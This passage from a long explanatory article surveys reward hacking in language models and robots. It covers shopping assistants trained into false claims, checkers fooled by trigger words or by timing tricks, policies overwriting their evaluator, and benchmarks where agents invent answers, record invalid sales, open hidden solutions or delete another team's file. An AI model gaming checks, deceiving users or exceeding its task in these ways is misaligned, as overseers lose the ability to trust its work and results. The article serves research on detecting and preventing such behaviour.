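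With immediate feedback, ratings rose during training while true utility fell, which fits Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. True utility averaged −0.71, worse than if shoppers had bought nothing. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of shoppers must have bought something unsuitable. With hindsight, true utility rose during training and ended modestly above zero. Learning about the purchased product brought most of the gain, and full hindsight added only 0.05 or 0.06.

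Immediate feedback did more harm under PPO than under DPO, perhaps because PPO keeps generating new answers and reinforcing those that the reward model overrates. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern as Llama-2-7B. Liang and colleagues also found that hindsight helped when assistants recommended restaurants or online courses. These tasks have the same design as the shopping task but use different attributes, such as the freshness of the fish or whether a course offers a certificate. The effect therefore isn't limited to shopping, but these tasks don't test a very different kind of advice.

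*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what immediate feedback had taught the same models, varying only what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had the required feature. When this information was missing, Llama-3-8B claimed the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the assistant had information that the feature was absent, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's beliefs, estimated from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, changed less than its claims, so training had mainly changed what it told shoppers rather than confusing it about the products. The study did not include the models trained with hindsight, so it helps to explain the harm from immediate feedback but does not replicate the benefit of hindsight.

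The simulated shopper was roughly ten times the size of the assistant, so it probably had enough skill to catch a false claim. It lacked product information, whereas the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment lacked skill. A table of product attributes would have given the shopper that information before any purchase, so the shopping experiment can't separate the value of consequences from the value of telling raters the hidden facts. By contrast, when a pump breaks, people might not learn that its seal is cracked until a repair fails.

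### How people rated the advice

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to consult Llama-3-8B assistants trained with DPO. In each of ten scenarios, ten people used the assistant trained on immediate feedback and ten used the one trained with partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and received answers the researchers had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

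| Feedback in training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Before they saw the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally, although one gave much worse advice. According to *RLHS*, the assistant trained on immediate feedback gave false information in 80% of the ten scenarios, and the other did so in none. People's first ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the other assistant but not for the one trained on immediate feedback.

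Although the study had many participants, it tested only ten samples of each assistant's advice, because everyone in a scenario drew on the same prepared answers. Participants also had little at stake. They shopped to meet a requirement that the researchers had assigned, and earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work. Someone who has paid for a television and waited a week for it might judge bad advice more harshly, or might never check the resolution.

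All the feedback used in training came from Llama-3.1-70B. To check whether the model could stand in for people, the researchers showed each of ten training scenarios to thirty participants. In all ten, most participants preferred the same store as the model, and the model's shopping decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Participants gave their preferences after talking to the two stores' assistants, apparently without being told how the purchases turned out. The check therefore supports the simulated immediate feedback more than the hindsight feedback.

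### Effects outside shopping

Models trained with hindsight were also more truthful on unrelated tasks than models trained on immediate feedback. They did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Liang and colleagues report similar differences for Llama-3-8B on two other collections of tests, HaluEval and TrustLLM.

| Test | Before training | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
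|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, recognizing made-up answers | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, recognizing made-up content in summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM, average accuracy on hallucination tests | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, share of answers that shift with the user's preference (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| TrustLLM, refusing to reveal private email addresses | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

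Many of the differences are small, and HaluEval measures whether a model can spot fabrications, not how often it produces them. Still, the training affected results on summaries and private email addresses even though it contained only shopping conversations. The feedback may have changed a general tendency to assert things without support. If so, bad feedback on one kind of advice could make a model less reliable at other tasks, and an evaluation limited to shopping would miss this.

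### When the outcome report is wrong

Simulated hindsight depends on the quality of the simulator, but it can help even when the simulator makes mistakes. Suppose the simulator wrongly labels an unsuitable television as suitable 20% of the time, whatever the assistant told the shopper. In the example of the shop without 8K sets, the false claim then has a hindsight value of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is still below the 0 for a truthful answer. The false claim would score higher only if the simulator were wrong more than half the time. The assistant can raise its reward under immediate feedback by making the shopper more confident, but under simulated hindsight its wording doesn't affect how often the simulator is wrong.

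Liang and colleagues tested this by having the assistant's own model simulate the outcomes instead of the larger model. Under PPO, Llama-2-7B's true utility was 0.12 with this simulator, 0.18 with the larger one and −0.71 with immediate feedback. The accuracy of the outcomes in the main experiment is less clear. *RLHS* originally described them as ground-truth information supplied by the system. The later version describes them as simulations by Llama-3.1-70B but reports the same figures for partial hindsight. The main results are therefore safest to read as a test of fairly accurate outcome reports.

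The assistant can learn to exploit the simulator's errors even if it can't influence them, because it chooses which product to recommend. If the simulator wrongly predicts that every cheap television has 8K, the assistant will earn good ratings by recommending cheap televisions. When the assistant's own model simulates the outcomes, the assistant and the simulator are also likely to share mistakes. Training can then bring the assistant's claims closer to its beliefs, which would address much of the problem found in *Machine Bullshit*, but it can't correct those beliefs.

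A simulator may also lose accuracy through preference training. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) studies a language model that lists the possible outcomes of pushing an object and gives each a probability. At first, its estimates of the risk were off by only 2.4 percentage points. Further training on a truthful judge's preferences moved 33 to 43 points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred under the given conditions. Training on the outcomes instead moved at most 1.4 points. Since chat models usually go through preference training, developers should check a chat model's forecasts before using it to simulate consequences.

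The argument for hindsight fails if the assistant can influence the outcome report. A world model whose prompt includes the conversation may predict a satisfied customer based on the claim about 8K, repeating the shopper's mistake. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt. It is harder to keep the assistant's claims from influencing real customers. An assistant could tell a buyer that 8K will work after a future software update, and the buyer might report being satisfied in the meantime.

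An assistant can also affect which outcomes the rater learns about. In one failure that Liang and colleagues describe, the shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight presented the $950 model as the only suitable one, and the shopper bought it. The true utility was 770/950, or about 0.81, but the racks were adjustable as promised and the shopper never heard about the cheaper model. A rater with partial hindsight can't penalize this, although one with full hindsight could. Similarly, participants in the human study who bought nothing received no further information, so if an assistant had wrongly dismissed every product, their second ratings would not have revealed it.

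### Outcomes that take time

The simulated shopper learned immediately whether a television had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome like this may not capture consequences that unfold in several stages over a long period. Their assistants were also small by current standards, and no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison with larger ones. Some work from 2026 trains models on delayed outcomes but does not compare ratings of the same advice before and after its consequences.

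*Future-as-Label* (2026) trains models to predict whether a real event will happen by a given date, using only information from before an earlier cutoff. A resolver, which may use a language model to assess the evidence, then determines what happened, and the reward depends on the result. The events are already over when training takes place, so the forecast cannot influence them, as hindsight feedback requires. Doing the same for advice is harder because records of the past show only what followed from the choices people actually made, and not, for example, whether a different repair would have saved a pump.

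A simulator can show what would have happened after a different choice. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), language models bought produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. Optimizing a daily score for restocking individual products raised that score but lowered the 90-day profit, because the score left out delivery fees, ageing stock and limited cash. No one rated text in this experiment, so the short-sighted behaviour came from the choice of measurement.

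Bansal and colleagues then trained a model, Qwen3.8-27B, on results at the end of the 90 days. Each training run started between days 60 and 85 and earned a reward only if the final profit beat that of an earlier run from the same point. On a business it had not trained on, the model became more consistent. It withdrew its protection against short deliveries to customers 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 times without the training. The average profit was $1,489 higher, but this improvement is uncertain (standard error $1,133), and the business still lost money. A model could also game the final profit figure by pushing losses past day 90, so the researchers deducted the value of stock that would spoil before it could sell and the expected cost of customers who had begun ordering less.

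## Rewards from running code and checking answers

Carrying out every answer becomes practical when the answers are programs or calculations. Suppose a language model writes the program that controls the pump's motor. A computer can run the program on recorded pressure readings within a second and check whether it stops the motor whenever the inlet runs dry. The model has still only written text, but its reward now depends on what that text does when it runs. Researchers call the program that does the checking a verifier or checker, and they call the reward it returns a verifiable reward.

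For mathematics, a simpler checker extracts the final answer from the model's solution and compares it with a reference answer, without running the solution. As with code, a confident tone doesn't raise the reward, which is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such rewards and reports that most open reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, now depend on them.

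### Why laboratories prefer them

Verifiable rewards take little compute and need no human raters, and developers have widely assumed that they are hard to game. Resistance to gaming matters most in long training runs, where the policy's answers become less like those a learned reward model was fitted to. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model popularized verifiable rewards, avoided learned reward models partly for this reason. Retraining a reward model during the run would also have required extra compute. A set of tests isn't fitted to training data, and it gives the same result for a given program throughout training.

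Running a program exposes errors that a hurried reader might miss. If the pump program crashes, or leaves the motor running at a tested reading where it should stop, it fails however well its comments explain it. But the tests can't expose a mistake at a pressure they don't include. They also use recorded readings instead of a real pump, and those readings don't change when the program stops the motor, so a program that would switch a real pump on and off every second could still pass.

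### How checkers go wrong

Besides accepting wrong answers (false positives), checkers also reject correct ones (false negatives). Which error is more common depends on what the checker tests and who built it, according to Gupta and Joshi. Programs that match mathematical answers rarely accept a wrong one, but on average they reject 7–14% of correct ones, often because the notation differs. On general science questions, they reject roughly half of the correct answers.

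Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs, tend to pass some incorrect programs. HumanEval is a set of programming problems. When researchers increased its number of tests 80-fold, models' pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. In SWE-bench Verified, models have to fix bugs in real software. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from it, an automated attacker found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Language models that judge answers also tend to accept bad ones, and some approve a response that contains only a colon.

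An earlier survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal, cited by Gupta and Joshi, presents verifiable rewards as effectively eliminating reward hacking because a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. This is largely true of the proof itself. The proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Rewarding a valid proof of the wrong statement is still a scoring failure, like rewarding the height of the Lego block. An audit of five benchmarks for formal proofs produced 4,833 findings, including trivially true statements and loopholes in the surrounding software.

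### When training exploits a false positive

Many developers train with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the others':

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose one wrong answer in a group of eight passes because of a flaw in the checker, and the other seven fail. The wrong answer has an advantage of about 2.6. If the other seven are correct and also pass, all eight rewards are equal and the wrong answer's advantage is zero. Training can therefore strongly reinforce a false positive on problems the policy can't yet solve, without reinforcing it on problems the policy has mastered.

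A policy can't learn to exploit a checker that errs at random. If a checker accepts wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones with probability ρ⁻, whatever the answers contain, a correct answer's average reward exceeds a wrong answer's by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

As long as J is positive, correct answers receive higher rewards on average, and the noise mostly slows learning. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J only 0.2. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard set of math problems, compared with 75.9% without the noise. However, a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were flipped, so the formula does not predict every case.

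Checker errors that the policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the trained policy answered 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% after training with a clean checker. When the checker accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy got stuck at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because the policy did not learn to use it.

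The damage depended on how often the policy initially produced the trigger, multiplied by how much more reward answers with the trigger earned than answers without it. A trigger that is rewarded half the time raises the expected reward of a policy that solves 10% of problems honestly, but not of one that solves 70%. If the policy's honest accuracy quickly passes the rate at which the trigger is rewarded, the policy therefore has little time to learn the trigger.

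Earlier training can make it easier for a model to start hacking. In another experiment covered by the survey, six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to hack, and their true performance levelled off. A related study let the policy overwrite its own evaluator. The policy backed off after its early attempts failed, but it later succeeded, most easily when honest solutions earned little reward.

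A checker can also accept some wrong answers without accepting a larger share of them as training continues. Incomplete tests for simple Python problems inflated one model's training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on held-out problems did not suffer, and the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps. By contrast, in a set of logic puzzles, the checker checked only the labels that a model's answer gave to the examples. Models trained with it listed the labels one by one instead of finding the rule behind them, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. Unlike a gap in one Python test, which helps with only one problem, listing labels works on every puzzle of this kind.

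Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and small models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and none trains agents that carry out long tasks with tools.

### Errors that many prompts share

The formula for the optimum of training with a KL penalty suggests that false positives, wrong answers that the checker accepts, should be fairly harmless. Every accepted answer has a reward of 1, so training multiplies the probability of each one by the same factor. If the model starts with one accepted error for every nine correct answers to a prompt, it ends with the same ratio. Real training departs from this prediction because all prompts share one set of parameters, so an update on one prompt changes the answers to others.

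Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured the effect with a tiny network that learned 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems had the same wrong answer without changing the checker's overall error rate. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had a different wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5%, and the network's final accuracy was 97.4%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, an average of 16% of accepted answers were wrong after training, and accuracy was 84.0%.

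When the checker for one problem rejects a wrong answer, training lowers that answer's probability. Because the problems share parameters, the probability also falls somewhat on problems whose checkers accept the answer. If every checker accepts it, nothing lowers its probability. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that accepted the wrong answer no longer made a difference. When all of them accepted it, between 2% and 56% of answers were wrong, depending on the run. With a learning rate three times as high, the error became more common in every run.

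Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a checker that removed the same number of accepted errors. Removing the shared error gave 8 points more accuracy than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points more at the higher learning rate. For the pump program, it would therefore make sense to fix a loophole that works in every test before a larger number of oddities that each affect one test. The size of the effect in a large language model is unknown, because the network had only about 100,000 parameters and the researchers had planted the errors in its initial training.

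Finding the accepted errors is difficult because the training reward can't reveal them. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, true accuracy is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 40%. The reward has improved, but accuracy has fallen from 54% to 48%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that accuracy falls whenever

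p · q′ > (1 − q) · p′,

where q′ and p′ are the rates at which q and p change.

They also prove that the full training record, including every answer, verdict and gradient, looks the same whether all accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, so a monitor with access only to this record can't distinguish the two cases. They propose auditing some accepted answers using outside information about correctness, then adjusting training based on the results. For example, an audit could run a few of the accepted programs on a real pump. When they trained a language model on the checker alone, the reward rose but correctness fell. Adding audits reversed the decline in correctness.

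### Gaming a stopwatch

A checker can also measure a physical quantity, such as the time a program takes on a real processor. *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a language model to write faster programs for graphics processors, with a reward based on measured running time. These processors can run several queues of instructions at once, but the timer covered only the main queue. Some programs moved work into other queues, so the timer stopped before that work had finished. The developers found this exploit in about a third of the 250 programs. They fixed the timer by making it wait for every queue.

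A better simulator would not have helped, because the hardware was real and the clock was accurate. The program used only software to control when its work took place relative to the measurement. If a pump's current sensor took a reading once a minute, a program that had the schedule could similarly game its reward by running the motor only at those moments.

### How often current models cheat

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested finished models in eight settings where an unintended action would score well. In one setting, the model had to complete several written tasks, and a program would check only that each had an answer in the right format. One task file was empty, and the researchers counted the model as gaming if it invented an answer without mentioning the empty file. In another setting, the model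 played a salesperson who could reach a quota only by recording invalid sales. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 gamed the most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 gamed the least.

The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which included verifiable rewards. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which is consistent with the large amount of code in the training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verifiable rewards, because some of the models also trained with reward models and one pair also differed in training on preferences. The earlier models sometimes failed at complicated tasks before they had a chance to cheat, so greater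 skill probably explains part of the rise.

More reasoning when answering had a weaker effect. All six models gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Telling a model not to use the specific exploit reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started at a low rate. These instructions nearly eliminated invalid sales but helped less with programming, and developers can write them only if they know the exploit in advance.

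Often a person or another model has to judge whether a model has cheated, and both make mistakes. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on such judgments by planting opportunities to cheat and having a program record whether a model used any of them. Models played text games such as Wordle with access to a simulated file system, which might contain the solution or the game's source code with a deliberate bug. In two-player games, a model could also read or alter its opponent's instructions.

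Twelve models each played every game in five series of three rounds. Averaged over the four kinds of opportunity to cheat, the models cheated in 17.2% of series, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. They exploited planted bugs in 34.8% of series but opened hidden solutions in only 12.7%. Opening the solution file counted as cheating even if the model didn't use it, so the 12.7% figure may be somewhat high.

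Five of the models also played easier and harder versions of three games. Most cheated more as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. This matches the pattern in training, where false positives increase reward most when honest success is rare. Forbidding hacking lowered the cheating rate in all five models but did not bring it to zero. Telling the models they would be replaced if they lost made little difference. In longer series, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) has since extended the method to coding and other command-line tasks.

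More recent models vary even more widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) and *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) report some of the results.

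| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Faisal |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers agents that cross a boundary to reach their goal, as well as agents that game a checker. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

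Cheating rates also depend on how much opportunity a test offers. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. On cybersecurity tasks, five models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese press report on the study. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found a rate of 33.0% in a different cybersecurity test with 22 models. Strict instructions with a list of forbidden actions lowered the rate to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to cheat.

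Agents that work together can also copy each other's exploits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before seeing any teammate's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's attempt.

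### Checkers and learned judges on the same task

Researchers can't tell from a finished model's cheating rate which reward caused the cheating, because developers combine several kinds of training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that trained models on mathematics using rewards from either a rule-based answer checker or a language model fine-tuned to judge answers. The rule-based checker rejected some correct answers, which limited the final accuracy. With the fine-tuned judge, the reward began to diverge from true accuracy near step 450, as the policy learned to fool the judge. Another judge, also learned from data, classified answers without writing out an assessment, and the policy did not fool it.

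These judges compared answers with a reference, so they were not preference models. Kenton and colleagues compared an answer checker with a judge that was not a preference model either. Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment comes closer to comparing answer checking with a preference model. In that experiment, training on right answers did better than training on reward models fitted to human judgments. But those reward models were not given the passages, and a preference model need not have that disadvantage. The experiment therefore probably overstates the benefit of checking answers instead of predicting preferences.

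## Simulated physics compared with real hardware

A computer can test a pump-control program in a second, but a robot that repairs pumps needs minutes for each attempt and may damage itself or the pump. Developers therefore train most robots in simulators, which can run thousands of copies of a robot at once, faster than real time. The reward then comes from consequences that the simulator calculates, with some errors. A robot that practises on a real pump avoids those errors, though someone still has to measure whether the repair worked.

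### How simulator errors turn into reward

A physics simulator works in steps of a few milliseconds. At each step, it uses the motor commands and the position and speed of every body to calculate where everything will be at the next. Contact is especially hard to calculate. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) explains that real materials deform under pressure and alternate between sticking and slipping, while simulators often model contact as single points or as springs and dampers. The values for friction and mass may also be wrong. Few simulators model batteries, so a simulated motor can deliver a sudden burst of torque when a real one would be short of voltage.

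A policy can exploit an error in the simulator without representing it as an error. Suppose a robot is rewarded for the distance it covers, and the simulator models contact with the floor slightly wrong, so that a vibrating foot creeps forward a fraction of a millimetre with each vibration. Early in training, random motor commands sometimes make the foot vibrate. This moves the robot forward and raises the reward, so the update makes vibration more likely. After enough updates, the robot slides across the floor without taking a step.

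If J(π) is the average total reward of policy π, its sim-to-real gap is

G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|.

Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap and use "reality gap" for the differences between the two environments. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, because a robust policy may work in both environments.

Suppose a simulated bolt sometimes jumps into its thread when a wrench strikes it. Two policies for closing the pump housing might then score as follows.

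| Policy | Simulated reward | Real reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the bolt until it is tight | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Strike the bolt with the wrench | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

Training in this simulator favours striking the bolt. The simulator ranks the two policies in the wrong order, which is stronger evidence of exploitation than a large gap between simulated and real performance. A large gap alone would not prove exploitation, since a policy can also fail on real hardware because it is fragile.

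Simulator errors can also penalize good behaviour. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode in which a policy correctly placed a can in a basket. The physics engine, PhysX, registered an overlap between the can and the basket wall, although the two were not touching. It removed the overlap in one step, which accelerated the can from 0.2 to 22 metres per second and threw it out of the basket. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one model's 44 failures involved such a false impulse. After the researchers corrected a threshold in the engine, the model succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before.

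Zhou and colleagues studied how finished policies are scored, but a robot trained in a simulator with the same fault would learn to avoid baskets. In another benchmark, they found objects that stuck to an open gripper. A policy trained on that benchmark could get reward for carrying objects without learning to grip them.

### Why a better simulator is still exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds its definition on the reversed ranking. Let T be the real transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after every state and action, and let T̂ be the simulator's version. For a given task and set of policies, the pair is exploitable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

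J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T̂(π′) > J_T̂(π).

This has the same form as Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable pair of rewards, but their proof does not apply here because it relies on expected reward being linear in the policy's visit counts, and changing the physics changes those counts. The new proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so the value changes smoothly as those probabilities change.

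The rest of the argument is similar to the one for rewards. Unless the real and simulated values rise fastest in exactly the same direction, some small change of policy raises the simulated value and lowers the real one. So when policies can adjust their probabilities freely, a simulator is safe from exploitation only if it ranks policies exactly as the real environment does, or if one of the two environments gives every policy the same value. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help.

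Restricting a robot to a finite list of policies protects less against flaws in the model than against flaws in the reward. The paper gives an example with a finite list in which every imperfect model can be exploited.

It does offer a guarantee for developers who can tolerate small reversals. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Call a pair ε-exploitable if the simulator and the world disagree about the order of two policies, each by a margin of more than ε in total reward. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models give to any event one step later. No such disagreement can occur as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for discount factor γ, is no longer than

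H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires δ = 0.0001, so planning roughly ten times as far ahead needs a model with a hundredth of the error. The same relationship holds in the paper's simpler sufficient condition, 1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ).

The formula is hard to apply to an ordinary physics engine. Its δ is the worst error anywhere, including in situations that the robot never reaches. If the engine and the world are both deterministic, even a tiny difference between their next states makes δ equal to 1 and shrinks the safe horizon to 1 + ε. The theory also assumes finite numbers of states and actions. It explains why small errors can do more harm over longer plans, but it can't be used to certify a particular simulator. It also doesn't predict how often training finds a harmful reversal, because the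 main theorem counts even negligible ones.

### Policies trained inside learned models

Developers can train a neural network on recordings from a real robot and use it as the simulator, instead of writing the physics by hand. This network, called a world model, predicts what the robot's camera will see after each action. It can capture materials that are difficult to simulate with handwritten physics, but its predictions become unreliable for actions that are rare in the recordings, and training a policy tends to produce such actions.

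In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. They recorded 16.5 hours of unstructured movement on the real robot, used the recordings to train a world model with 1.4 billion parameters, and trained the policy entirely inside that model. The policy exploited errors in the model's predictions. In one case, it moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose, and the predicted box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance while the predicted box slid towards it.

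The researchers then ran the exploiting policies on the real robot. The real box did not move, and the recordings supplied examples of the situations that the world model had predicted wrongly. Seven rounds of this procedure added 4.4 hours of data. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, while a policy that imitated human demonstrations succeeded in 7. The paper shows corrected predictions but reports no success rate from before the corrections, so their contribution to the final result is unknown.

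Similar failures occur when training starts from a policy that already works. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that several baseline fine-tuning runs partly collapsed into actions that were useless or nonsensical in reality but earned high reward in the learned model. The effect was strongest when the policy kept returning to a narrow set of imagined high-reward states. *PlayWorld* recommends using results on the real robot to decide when to stop training, or penalizing the policy for moving away from its pretrained behaviour, as the KL penalty does for language models. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead reduces the influence of predicted segments that appear heavily hallucinated.

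A world model can produce realistic-looking video and still be unsafe to train in. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends checking whether policies rank in the same order in the model as on real robots, and whether training in the model improves results on real robots. The first check matches the theoretical definition of exploitation, but testing a few existing policies can't rule out an exploit that further training would find.

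### Randomizing and correcting the simulator

A common remedy is domain randomization, in which developers vary friction, mass, delays and other properties between simulated episodes. The policy then needs a high average reward across many versions of the physics. Suppose striking the bolt earns 1 in a fifth of the versions and nothing in the rest, while turning it earns 0.8 in all of them. Striking averages only 0.2, so training favours turning. Aljalbout and colleagues list randomization among the methods behind recent successes in moving policies from simulators to robots.

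Randomization protects against exploits that depend on a particular value of a property the developers vary, but it does much less against faults that every version shares. If every version uses the same faulty rule for detecting collisions, changing the coefficient of friction may not remove the fault. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in their multiplication experiment, where wrong answers accepted on every problem did more harm than scattered ones.

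Developers can also measure the real machine and correct the simulator to match, or train on a mixture of simulated and real data. Measurement works well for the properties developers think to measure. Running an exploiting policy on the robot, as Amigo and colleagues did, can reveal errors that nobody suspected. But this reveals only the errors that policy reached, and the next policy may reach others, which is presumably why the team needed several rounds.

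### Learning to walk on a real floor

In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a four-legged, 1.2-kilogram robot both in a simulator and on real hardware. The robot's design follows a simulated "ant" that researchers have long used to test learning algorithms.

In early simulated experiments, policies earned high rewards by jittering the robot's feet with motor commands that switched rapidly between extremes. This moved the simulated robot forward but not the real one, because the policies relied on the simulator's inaccurate treatment of movement and contact. Lupu and colleagues then adjusted the softness and damping of the simulated contacts until rapid motor commands no longer made the simulated robot slide. They also slowed the response of the simulated motors, because the original controller reacted too aggressively to small errors.

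The researchers trained 2,304 policies in simulation and selected ten, with simulated speeds spread between 13 and 23 centimetres per second. Each policy then controlled the real robot for ten minutes without further learning. All ten moved the robot in the right direction, so the simulator captured the most important features of the machine. But the policy that was fastest in simulation ranked sixth on the robot. This kind of reversal in ranking defines exploitability, and it appeared in ordinary walking policies with no visible trick. Some of the reordering may be chance, since each policy had a single ten-minute run and the robot sometimes became tangled in its cables.

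For learning directly on the hardware, a webcam above the robot tracked one printed marker on its body and another on the floor. The reward at time t was

r_t = (p_t − p_(t−1)) · u_t,

where p_t is the measured position of the robot and u_t is an arrow of length one that points in the required direction. A movement of 3 centimetres along the arrow earns 3 centimetres of reward, the same movement sideways earns nothing, and a movement backwards costs 3. When the robot left a circle with a radius of 30 centimetres, the arrow turned to point back to the centre. The robot could therefore walk back and forth indefinitely without someone carrying it to the start.

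Rocking on the spot brings no lasting gain under this reward, because each backward movement cancels the reward for the forward one. Jittering the feet also brings no lasting gain unless the robot moves forward.

Lupu and colleagues ran two learning algorithms on the robot, in five trials of 80 minutes each. Every half second, the simpler one, SARSA(λ), chose one of eight leg movements that the researchers had designed. In all five trials it learned to walk at 2 to 4 centimetres per second within about an hour. The other, Soft Actor-Critic, used a neural network to set the joint positions directly, and it also learned to walk in every trial. People sometimes had to pause the robot to untangle its cables, and one leg broke during the experiments.

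The researchers had used the simulator to choose settings for SARSA(λ), so the hardware runs were not entirely independent of it. But each update to the policy depended on how far the real body had moved. Lupu and colleagues conclude that learning on hardware avoids simulator exploits because the policy trains under the true dynamics. This follows from the definition of a simulator exploit, which relies on differences between the simulated and true dynamics, so it would hold however long the robot trained.

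The reward may still have missed things the researchers wanted, because the camera recorded the robot's progress but not its wear. During development, walking gradually wore holes in the robot's feet and ground dust from the wooden floor, which changed the friction. The researchers fitted rubbery "socks" to protect the feet. The reward would not have favoured a slightly slower gait that spared them, at least until the damage began to slow the robot down.

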